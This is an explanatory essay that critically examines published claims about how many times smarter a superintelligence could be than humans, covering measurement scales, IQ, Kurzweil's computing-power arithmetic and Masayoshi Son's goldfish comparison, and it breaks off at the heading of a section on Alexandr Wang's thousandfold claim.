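# Published claims about how far superintelligence could surpass human intelligence

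## What a claim about the size of the gap has to specify

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Scientists, philosophers and company leaders have given very different estimates of how far it would surpass human intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has written of machine intelligence a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has spoken of a factor of 10,000. Others give no number but compare the gap to the one between humans and mice, while some sceptics expect a modest margin at most.

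At face value, Kurzweil's and Son's figures differ by a factor of 100,000. But Kurzweil's billion comes from computing power, while Son was talking about being "smarter", so they may not disagree and both could be right. It is also possible that neither figure is meaningful, because what they describe may not be something that can be expressed as a multiple.

### Definitions without an amount

The best-known definitions do little to specify the size of the gap. In the older one, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. The machine has to beat the cleverest human at each activity, but only the word "far" indicates by how much. Good's argument did not need a more precise margin. Designing machines is an intellectual activity,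 so a machine that beats every human at everything could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument requires only that some machine cross the threshold of outperforming every human. Good asked of the machines beyond that threshold, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Even the word "far" is easily dropped. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it when quoting Good's sentence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026) leaves it out, so a machine that "surpasses" every human by any margin, however small, would qualify.

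In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" humans in cognitive performance across nearly every field that matters. A chapter later he compared it with the best current human minds instead, and admitted that the definition was still quite vague. He came closest to giving an amount when he described a mind that is like a human one but "much faster". By "much" he meant something like several orders of magnitude, and he left the reader to interpret that sensibly.

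Other writers compare machines with a different group of humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also write of machines that "far surpass", but they mean surpassing biological humanity as a whole. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS News the example of an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all 8 billion people together. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which could mean each human separately or everyone at once. A 2024 explainer in The Conversation sets a lower bar, counting anything more intelligent than humans. A single machine could easily be superintelligent by Good's definition and fall well short of Tegmark's example.

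A claim about the size of the gap has to specify a quantity, a comparator (the person or group the machine is compared with) and a basis. "A thousand times smarter" could refer to calculations per second, tasks finished in a day or the score on a test. The quantity also has to lie on a scale where multiples are meaningful, which rules out many scales. The choice of comparator alone can change the answer enormously. If intellectual output simply adds up, a machine that matches the output of all 8 billion people produces 8 billion times as much as an average person and exactly as much as humanity as a whole. The basis may be a measurement, an extrapolation from a trend in hardware or an analogy with animals, and sometimes it is only a round number that seemed plausible.

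### Order, distance and multiples

The usual account of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens suggested that its members disagreed about what "measurement" meant. He defined it as assigning numerals to things by any consistent rule, and pointed out that different rules produce scales of different strength. The weakest of his four kinds of scale uses numerals only as labels, like the numbers on football shirts, and the other three are the ones that matter here.

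An ordinal scale gives only order. First and second place in a race, for example, show which runner finished ahead, but not whether they finished a hundredth of a second or ten minutes apart. The winner also didn't necessarily run twice as fast as the runner-up just because two is twice one.

On an interval scale, differences between values can be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, for example, is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Ratios are not meaningful, however, because the zero point is only a convention. The number 20 is twice 10, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36.

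On a ratio scale, such as weight, zero means none of the thing being measured. Ten kilograms is twice five kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds or ounces because changing the unit multiplies every value by the same number. Stevens offered a test for telling interval and ratio scales apart. If you can add a constant to every value and the scale still works, it is not a ratio scale.

Measures of intelligence largely fail this test. Stevens cited intelligence as something psychologists assess on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones. He thought they had no need to define zero intelligence, because most human attributes vary over a range that is small compared with the amount everyone has. A psychologist comparing two schoolchildren can therefore ignore the zero, much as people ignore absolute zero when they talk about the weather, but a claim that a machine is 10,000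 times as intelligent as a person requires a defined zero.

Stevens thought ratio scales were possible in psychology, though rare. His example was the sone scale of loudness, which rests on experiments where listeners judged the ratio between the loudness of two tones. A ratio scale of intelligence would need a comparable procedure for establishing that one mind has twice the intelligence of another, and ordinary intelligence tests include no such procedure.

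Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use it to guide the design of statistical software ignore both the classical criticisms and later developments in data analysis. But the dispute is largely about which statistics an analyst may calculate from which data. Whether or not one accepts Stevens's scheme, multiples such as "twice as warm" are not meaningful on a scale with an arbitrary zero, because moving the zero changes the ratio.

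### What an IQ score is

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the number most people reach for when they want to compare minds. It was once an actual quotient: testers divided a child's mental age by the child's age in years and multiplied by 100. Modern tests work differently. The publisher gives the test to a sample of people, usually a few thousand, and converts their raw scores into positions on a normal curve (the familiar bell shape) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores spread. The formula is

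IQ = 100 + 15 × z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a person stands above or below the average. An IQ of 115 therefore means a better result than about 84 per cent of the population. About one person in 44 reaches 130, and about one in 741 reaches 145. An IQ of 130 does not mean 30 per cent more of anything. It is a statement of rank.

IQ's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and ratios between IQs change when the conventions do. A person with an IQ of 140 seems to have twice the intelligence of a person with an IQ of 70. If the test's publisher had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would have scored 767 and 300, and the first would seem to have 2.6 times as much. Even the distances between IQs may not mean anything. IQ is a standard score, and a later table by Stevens, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*,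 lists standard scores among the interval scales with a question mark.

Another problem with very high IQs is that there are too few people. An IQ of 200 is (200 − 100) / 15 = 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. The share of a normal curve above that point is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, or one person in 76 billion. The world has about 8 billion people, so if everyone took the test and the scores followed the curve perfectly, the highest IQ would be about 195. On this scale, then, 200 stands for a rank that no living person would be expected to hold. Real scores may not follow the curve that far out, and a sample of a few thousand cannot show whether they do, so one in 76 billion should not be treated as an estimate of how rare some actual genius is.

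At higher IQs, the figures quickly become silly. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, or one person in a number with 784 digits. For an IQ of 10,000, that number has more than 94,000 digits. One can put such scores into the formula, but no test has ever measured the ability they are supposed to represent.

Bostrom makes a related point in *Superintelligence*. If somebody showed that a future machine would score 6,455 on the IQ scale, he argues, we would not know from the score alone what the machine could do. IQ is informative about humans because researchers have found that it correlates with other things. For example, people who score 130 are more likely than people who score 90 to excel at school and do well in mentally demanding jobs. Nobody has established any such pattern for machines that score 6,455. The AI might have a set of special-purpose algorithms that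 solve typical test questions with superhuman efficiency, yet lack the general intelligence of an ordinary adult. The objection also applies to lower scores, since a machine that scored 130 on a test written for people might not be able to do what people with an IQ of 130 usually can.

Rankings designed for machines also stop at the point where a system beats every human. The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google sort AI systems into levels, several of which, according to The Conversation, depend on the share of people a system equals or beats. "Competent" means as good as half of skilled adults, and "virtuoso" means able to do what 99 per cent of people could not. The top level is "superhuman". A system that narrowly beats everyone gets the same label as one that beats them by a wide margin, because there is nobody left to count.

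### Faster, more numerous or better

A claim can avoid all these difficulties by measuring something other than the quality of thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, draws a comparison with baking, where a person can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence along roughly these lines. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

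Speed and number lie on ratio scales because times and head counts have true zeros, so "a thousand times as fast" and "a thousand times as many" are meaningful claims. But *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it is not obvious how one would multiply quality by a particular factor. This is a reason to be suspicious of any precise multiple of "intelligence", which was very probably first calculated as a multiple of speed, copies, or computing hardware and later relabeled.

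The relabelling matters because equal gains of different kinds aren't worth the same amount. The post gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the work. The ten people would do much better on a job that splits into independent parts.

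Science may be an example on a larger scale. In the discussion under the post, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew, at a guess, by about as much, which would leave total output roughly unchanged. He blamed organisation, because researchers in a field can read and absorb only so many papers. Another commenter thought the remaining problems were harder because the easy ones had been solved, and described how experiments on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, went from simple to "insanely hard" within a few years. Neither expected output to rise a thousandfold with a thousand times as many scientists. The evidence is thin, since these are forum comments and the first relies on counts that the commenter had not put online.

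Bostrom goes further and argues that some gains in quality have no equivalent in number at all. One solitary genius wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and he doubts that an office building full of literary hacks could have produced its equal. He also notes that elephants and whales probably have more raw computational power in their brains than humans do. What they lack, on his account, is particular features of the human brain's architecture, such as whatever makes complex language possible. If he is right, a multiple of speed or hardware can mislead in both directions. A machine with a million times the computing power of a brain might think no better than a person, and a machine with no more computing power than a brain might solve problems that no crowd of people ever could. (He adds that any of the three forms could in time build the others, so the distinction matters most for describing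 a given machine at a given moment.)

Good expected computers to reach a "pulse repetition speed advantage of say a million over the brain", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. This figure compares how fast two kinds of component can fire, and Good did not infer from it that the machine would be a million times as intelligent as a person. He thought it fairly probable that, even with this advantage, an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", doing an enormous number of things at once.

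## Kurzweil's billionfold increase in computing power

Kurzweil's billionfold estimate is unusual among claims about superintelligence because he showed how he calculated it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he dated the "Singularity" to 2045, meaning the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. In a Q&A about the book, he wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

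### How he reached a billion

Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need about 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) to do what all the regions of a human brain do. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he multiplied this by 10 billion brains to get 10²⁶ cps for the whole human race.

The rest is about money. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed the steps from the book. Kurzweil wrote that the world was spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computation, and he expected this to reach $10¹² by 2030. By the mid-2040s, he thought, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps. The billion follows:

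$10¹² a year ÷ $10³ = 10⁹ purchases a year

10⁹ × 10²⁶ cps = 10³⁵ cps of new capacity a year

10³⁵ cps ÷ 10²⁶ cps = 10⁹

The billionfold figure is a ratio of hardware capacity and doesn't measure how well people or machines think. It compares the computing capacity that the world would produce in one year with the capacity of all human brains combined. The same hardware would have 10¹⁹ (ten billion billion) times the capacity of a single brain.

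The last step also makes the result less impressive than it looks. Once $1,000 buys as much computing power as humanity has, the multiple is just the yearly budget divided by $1,000. If Kurzweil had assumed that spending would stay at $10¹¹ a year, the multiple would have been 100 million.

The multiple depends even more on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The figure of 10¹⁶ cps is for a simulation that reproduces what each region does, without modelling every detail of every cell. For the detailed version, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² transactions per second and 10³ calculations per transaction to get 10¹⁹ cps. That figure reduces the multiple from a billion to a million. He also mentioned estimates 100 times lower than 10¹⁶ cps, which would raise it to 100 billion. The choice of brain estimate alone can therefore change the multiple by a factor of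 100,000.

The price of $1,000 comes from a curve. Kurzweil assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and that computers add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. In symbols, dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. He then let the money going into computing grow exponentially too, which makes the growth rate itself rise over time. The curve he matched to twentieth-century machines is

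log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where S is the number of cps that $1,000 buys.

The curve reaches 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 in 2049, the year Kurzweil gives in the appendix. For 2045, the formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps per $1,000, so a trillion dollars would buy 24 million times the capacity of all human brains. The billionfold figure he gives for 2045 is therefore about 40 times higher than his own formula implies.

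### Larger figures, and a smaller one

In the book's first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil also predicted that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. In the last chapter, *Epilogue* (2005), he estimated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle reach up to 10⁴² cps if it stayed cold. In the questions and answers, he added that letting it get hot would improve this by a factor of 100 million. He gave 10⁹⁰ cps for a universe "saturated with intelligence."

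These are again ratios of hardware to all human brains, and one can check them by dividing by 10²⁶.

| What Kurzweil describes | Capacity in cps | Multiple he states | Capacity ÷ 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware in one year, mid-2040s | 10³⁵ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| A cold one-kilogram computer | 10⁴² | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Civilisation in 2099 | 10⁶⁰ | "trillions of trillions", at least 10²⁴ | 10³⁴ |
| The universe | 10⁹⁰ | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁶⁴ |

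The figure for the small computer is correct, but the one for the universe should be 10⁶⁴, not 10⁶⁰. Using his higher estimate of 10¹⁹ cps per brain still gives 10⁶¹. This error makes no difference to readers, because they can't picture numbers this large. The two statements about the end of the century also differ by a factor of up to ten billion.

Kurzweil has also used "a billion" to make different comparisons. In the 2009 Big Think interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said that by 2045 we would have expanded the intelligence of "our human machine civilization" a billionfold. The baseline there is a civilisation that already includes computers, whereas in 2005 it was human intelligence alone. In the same interview he said that information technologies would be a billion times more powerful in 25 years, which compares computers only with older computers.

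Kurzweil gives a smaller number in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud and so "expand our intelligence millions-fold" by 2045. The cover has "a millionfold". This figure is for the enhancement of our own minds beyond what biology gave us, so it doesn't replace the earlier billionfold figure, which was for everything the computer industry makes in a year. In the introduction he describes the enhancement as adding "millions of times the computational power", so the millionfold figure also began as one for hardware.

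The two figures can be reconciled, but the change of comparator doesn't explain the difference. If 10 billion people shared a billion times humanity's computing power equally, each would get a billion times the power of one brain. A millionfold enhancement for everyone would use a thousandth of that power. Kurzweil may think that most computing power in 2045 will be used for something other than extending people's minds, or he may have lowered his expectations.

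### The objections from AI Impacts

AI Impacts asked why the Singularity should happen at a billion in particular. On Kurzweil's figures, by the early 2030s the world would already be producing as much computing power each year as all of humanity has. He did not count this as a singularity because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why the later event would transform society if the earlier one would not. They suggested that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, because something disruptive should surely have happened by then. I think this is right, and it means the number is a guess about how much hardware would be more than enough. Kurzweil didn't derive it from any theory of how hardware affects intelligence.

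AI Impacts also objected that Kurzweil, who wanted to compare the world's machines with the world's brains, counted every existing brain but only the machines built in a single year. It called this a minor gap, and a short calculation supports that. If production doubles every year, the previous year's machines add half of the latest year's output, the year before that adds a quarter, and so on. Even if no computer ever broke, the total would be at most twice the latest year's output. Correcting the mistake would therefore turn one billion into at most two billion, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

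Software is a more serious problem. A computer with 10²⁶ cps does nothing intelligent without a suitable program, as Kurzweil knew. AI Impacts quotes him as writing that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software of intelligence is "even more critical". In *The Six Epochs* he similarly wrote that brain size in animals and capacity in computers help make intelligence possible but are not the only things that determine it.

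Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were doubling every year, and he thought working models of brain regions would soon follow. AI Impacts replied that this shows software developing "fast" in some sense, but that he never compared the pace of that development with hardware's or measured it in years. It also noted that others, such as Allen, disputed how quickly our understanding of the brain was growing.

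Even if the software arrives on time, the billionfold figure still measures only hardware. Kurzweil argued that machines will match human intelligence once we understand how the brain works, and that they would have some advantages over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity all the time. AI Impacts pointed out that having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall. Neither of Kurzweil's claims establishes how a billion times more hardware would affect the intelligence of a machine that already works.

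One of Kurzweil's examples shows how hard it is to quantify a gain in intelligence. In Kurzweil (2001), *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he imagined scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and also work a million times faster, and wrote that an hour would then bring a century of progress. But a million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century. The millionfold gain in intelligence adds nothing to the result, presumably because he had no way to include it in the calculation.

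### How the hardware forecast has held up

The early steps of the forecast can now be tested. In 2005 Kurzweil expected 10¹⁶ cps, his figure for one brain, to cost about $1,000 by 2020, though in the appendix he put this around 2023.

Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. His 2005 formula implied an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023, which is about 20 times the increase he reports. If we start from the formula's value for 2005, about 5 × 10¹⁰ cps, then $1,000 bought roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2023, or a twentieth of the computing power of a brain.

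The reason is that the growth did not speed up as he had assumed. In his 2001 essay he reported that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The formula continues this acceleration, with a doubling time of 14 months in 2005, 11 months in 2023 and about 8 months in 2045. An increase of 11,200 times in 18 years equals one doubling every 16 months, the figure he also gives in the 2024 book. He still writes there that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

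*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, gives a still slower rate, with computing power per dollar growing about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, doubling about every 20 months. Kurzweil's graph tracks the best price achieved at each date, which may explain some of the difference.

Small differences in the growth rate have a large effect on the multiple. Kurzweil assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion on computing in 2045. If computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months from 2005 onwards, which is growth of about 1.7 times a year, that money would buy about 500 times the capacity of all human brains. If it grows 1.5 times a year, the money would buy about five times their capacity. Higher spending would raise both figures in proportion, and Genewein and colleagues report that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5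 times a year for the last decade. But raising the multiple from 500 to a billion through spending alone would take two million trillion dollars.

Kurzweil credits Google's A3 cloud system with about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023, enough for 2,600 brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each. The best AI models of that year included OpenAI's GPT-4, which Kurzweil describes as an encouraging step toward general intelligence. Few people would have called it 2,600 times as intelligent as a person. Either the brain does far more than 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or the software of 2023 used the hardware poorly, or intelligence does not increase in proportion to computing power.

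### What a billion times the computing power might buy

Progress in AI depends on algorithms as well as hardware, so researchers often use a measure called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the calculations to train an equally good model, adopting it triples effective compute, just as tripling the hardware would.

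Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down to ten. They say ten is at the lower end of published estimates and warn that each factor is uncertain. At this rate, effective compute grows by a factor of a billion in nine years, but without better algorithms it would take nearly 16.

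The simplest use for this extra computing power would be to run more copies of an AI. Genewein and colleagues calculate that after ten years, for each AI instance that can run today, more instances could run than there are people. They add that this might not happen, because better models may each need much more computing power and companies may spend a large part of the total on research or simulations. Running a billion copies would not improve the quality of each copy.

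The increase gives much less in uses where the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that looked for proofs by combining axioms. With ten axioms to choose from at each step, a twenty-step proof has 10²⁰ possible combinations. A computer that can just manage to try them all could, with a billion times the power, try 10²⁹, enough to find proofs of 29 steps instead of 20. Good programs don't search blindly, however, and avoiding blind search is arguably the whole point of intelligence.

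Modern AI falls somewhere between these two cases, and test results allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The best score has lately been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year.

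If effective compute grows tenfold in the same year, each tenfold increase corresponds to a gain of 14 to 15 points. A billionfold increase is nine tenfold increases, so by this estimate it would correspond to roughly 130 points, about three times the 41-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. That would be a very large improvement, but it would be hard to describe it as billionfold.

The estimate depends heavily on the period chosen, because the index rose more slowly before 2024. Over the whole three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the average was less than 12 points a year, and at that rate a billionfold increase would add about 106 points. The estimate also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold, each tenfold increase adds fewer points, and the total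 falls to about 97.

A worse problem is that nobody has observed anything close to nine factors of ten on this index. At tenfold a year, the period from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra covers three and a half factors of ten. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power behind it, have predicted improvements very well over a limited range, but that performance eventually levels off and simple versions of these laws sometimes fail. They leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will produce linear or exponential growth in capabilities. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, growth could be faster than either. A model that scored almost 300 points would presumably solve every problem on today's tests, so Epoch AI would need much harder tests to distinguish a score of 300 from one of 250.

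The points also can't be converted into multiples of intelligence, because the index, like the Celsius scale, has no true zero. GPT-6 Astra's 167 is 1.33 times GPT-4's 125.8, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the ratio would be 2.6. Even the estimate of three more improvements assumes that a point represents the same difference everywhere on the index.

### From computing power to "a billion times smarter"

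Kurzweil moved easily from claims about hardware to claims about ability. "We're going to be funnier, we're going to be better at music," he has said, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Others apply the billionfold figure directly to intelligence, without reference to hardware. Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google X, became the best-known source of the claim that AI will be a billion times smarter than people. The website for Gawdat's *Scary Smart* gives the date as 2049. Walker & Dunlop's summary of a conversation with him gives the same figure but the date 2045.

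The number probably comes from Kurzweil. The dates are the two he used in 2005, one for the Singularity and the other for when $1,000 buys the computing power of humanity. A January 2022 article in the newspaper La Presse also attributed to Gawdat the statement that we will experience 20,000 years of progress in the next century instead of 100. Kurzweil had written almost the same sentence in 2001.

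As the claim was repeated, "more powerful", which Kurzweil had worked out in calculations per second, became "smarter" or "more intelligent". The comparison also shifted from all human intelligence to "humans", and in La Presse to "the human brain". If the La Presse article meant a single brain, its claim about hardware is ten billion times smaller than Kurzweil's. It is still a much bolder claim about intelligence, because Kurzweil at least used a quantity that can be multiplied.

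Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, answered the article in a blog post, *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*. He wrote that such predictions had no scientific basis and that researchers did not agree about the pace of progress. Research can stagnate on one problem for a long time and then move quickly after a breakthrough. He thought that the more accurate such a prediction seems, the more wary of it people should be. He also questioned Gawdat's credentials, which is a weaker argument because he had just said that even the best AI researchers couldn't make the prediction.

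Bengio saw no reason why we couldn't build machines at least as smart as ourselves, since brains are machines. He was confident that we could go further, because an AI could have access to more data and memory and lack some of the biases that evolution left in human reasoning. But he wrote that it was "far from certain" that we could build AIs wildly more intelligent than ourselves, because many computational problems run into "an exponential wall of difficulty" and we have yet to discover the limits of intelligence.

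Every known method for solving NP-hard problems exactly takes time that, in the worst cases, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The search for proofs ran into the same limit. This is a good argument against assuming that a billion times the computing power would give a billion times the ability. It is a weaker argument that machines will stay close to human ability, because humans face the same limit and mostly get by with approximate answers, and nobody knows how much better than ours such answers could be.

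Bengio has since led the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks. According to Genewein and colleagues, the 2025 edition found that performance on many tests had improved faster in recent years, and that models had reached the top of the scale on many of them. This is relevant to Bengio's point that progress is hard to predict, since it could have slowed instead. The finding does not support Gawdat's figure of a billion, because once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, it can't be used to measure how much better the next one is.

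## Multiples stated by company leaders: Son's 10,000 and Wang's 1,000

Unlike Kurzweil, company leaders usually give their multiples in speeches or social media posts, where audiences don't expect a calculation. Since at least 2023, Masayoshi Son has predicted machines 10,000 times as smart as people. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote about a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than humans.

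Both men have money at stake. SoftBank owns the chip designer Arm and is a major backer of OpenAI. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year on capital investment, most of it for AI. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, the company Wang used to run. Elon Musk, who has made similar claims, develops AI himself. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to ask for evidence.

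### Son's predictions from 2017 to 2025

In February 2017 Son told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that computers would overtake human intelligence within 30 years. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported that a computer would by then have an IQ 1,000 times the average human's. That would be an IQ of 100,000, on a scale where people score no higher than about 195. Pressman was paraphrasing, and Son may have put it differently.

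Son made his next prediction in October 2023, at SoftBank's conference in Tokyo. According to Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023), he said that AI would be 10 times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030. *Awakening the AGI God* (Colquhoun, 2023) reported the same speech but gave the prediction as AI being ten times smarter than "humans" within a decade. It also reported that Son expected artificial superintelligence within 20 years, and that it would surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000.

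The two reports differ by only a few words, but they describe very different levels of intelligence. If intelligence simply adds up across people, ten times all of humanity is 80 billion times an average person. If the 10,000 then referred to one person, AI would have to become 8 million times less intelligent between 2030 and 2043. Son must have meant the same comparison both times, either with humanity or with an individual. His later statements fit an individual better.

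In June 2024 Son told SoftBank's shareholders that he was born to bring about superintelligence. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, described the machines Son had in mind as 10,000 times smarter than "even the most intelligent person on the planet". In the headline, the comparison is only with "a human". Neither phrase is a quotation from Son. That year he predicted that AI would be one to ten times as smart as humans by 2030 and 10,000 times as smart by 2035.

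Son repeated the number in December 2025, when he met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul. SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be 10,000 times smarter than us."

| When Son spoke | Multiple | Compared with | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 1,000 (IQ) | The average human | 2047 |
| October 2023 | 10 | All of humanity (Fortune) or humans (Colquhoun) | 2030, or within a decade |
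| October 2023 | 10,000 | Human intelligence | 2043 |
| June 2024 | 1 to 10 | Humans | 2030 |
| June 2024 | 10,000 | The most intelligent person, or a human (Daniel) | 2035 |
| December 2025 | 10,000 | "Us" | No date reported |

Between October 2023 and June 2024, Son brought forward his date for AI reaching 10,000 times human intelligence by about eight years, from 2043 to 2035. The earlier forecast starts from 10 times human intelligence in 2030, which implies that AI's intelligence would multiply by about 1.7 each year. The later forecast starts from between one and ten times in 2030, which implies that it would multiply by four to six each year.

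The multiple did not change. If Son had calculated it from a trend, it would probably have changed occasionally as he updated his estimate of the trend. The constant figure makes more sense if 10,000 is his definition of superintelligence. In that case only the date is a forecast, and he could revise it without changing the multiple. This reading doesn't explain why he chose 10,000 rather than 500 or a million.

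### Humans, goldfish and elephants

A comparison Son made in Seoul in 2025 may help explain his figure of 10,000. He told Lee that the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's is 10,000 times, and that AI will stand where humans stand now while "we become fish". He had also used goldfish in his 2023 speech, with a picture on a slide, but only to represent people who refused to use AI rather than everyone.

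Son did not name a unit in the remarks that SpaceDaily quotes, and RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, which has the same quotations, doesn't give one either. The most likely candidate is the number of neurons, the cells that process signals in the brain.

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension, counted the neurons' nuclei in small samples and scaled up. For fish, the best-studied species is the zebrafish, a small relative of the goldfish. An adult zebrafish has roughly 10 million neurons, and

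86 billion ÷ 10 million = 8,600,

which is close to Son's 10,000. A goldfish is bigger and probably has more neurons, which would make the ratio smaller. A zebrafish larva has only about 100,000, which would raise it to 860,000. Weight gives a similar answer to the adult count: a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and a goldfish's about a tenth of a gram, a ratio of 14,000.

Son might also have meant the connections between neurons, which nobody has fully counted in an adult human or a goldfish. If each neuron has about as many connections in both species, the ratio of connections is about the same as the ratio of neurons, and if human neurons have more, the ratio of connections is larger. So 10,000 is reasonable as a rough statement about the size of brains.

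The claim is much weaker as a statement about intelligence, because neuron count doesn't measure intelligence. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but it isn't three times as smart. Brain weight doesn't measure intelligence either, since an elephant's brain is also about three times as heavy as ours.

A defender of neuron counts could reply that the location of the neurons matters. Almost 98 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. In the cerebral cortex, which does much of the reasoning and planning, a human has about 16 billion neurons, nearly three times the elephant's count of about 5.6 billion.

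This correction is sensible, but it doesn't work for the comparison with the goldfish. Fish have no neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, so a goldfish would score zero and a human would be infinitely more intelligent by this measure. One could instead count the neurons in the part of the fish's forebrain that corresponds to our cortex, but that ratio would differ from the one that seemed to support Son's 10,000. Choosing which neurons to count by checking which choice ranks humans first also seems arbitrary.

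Even a perfect measure would settle only half of Son's claim. Suppose that humans really are 10,000 times as intelligent as goldfish. It doesn't follow that machines will be 10,000 times as intelligent as humans. They might stop at twice our intelligence or go far beyond 10,000 times, and a goldfish can't tell us which. Son carried the number over from one pair to the other, and the reported remarks give no reason why the two gaps should be equal. (Philosophers and scientists have used animals more carefully than this, usually without a multiple.)

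Son's number would be easier to defend as a multiple of computing resources. The Google DeepMind researchers estimated that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes four years. By the rough conversion used for Kurzweil's billion, that increase would add 56 to 60 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 1.4 times the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. That could well happen before 2035. But Son was talking about intelligence, and nobody knows how such an improvement would compare with the difference between a goldfish and a person.

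### Wang's thousandfold superintelligence

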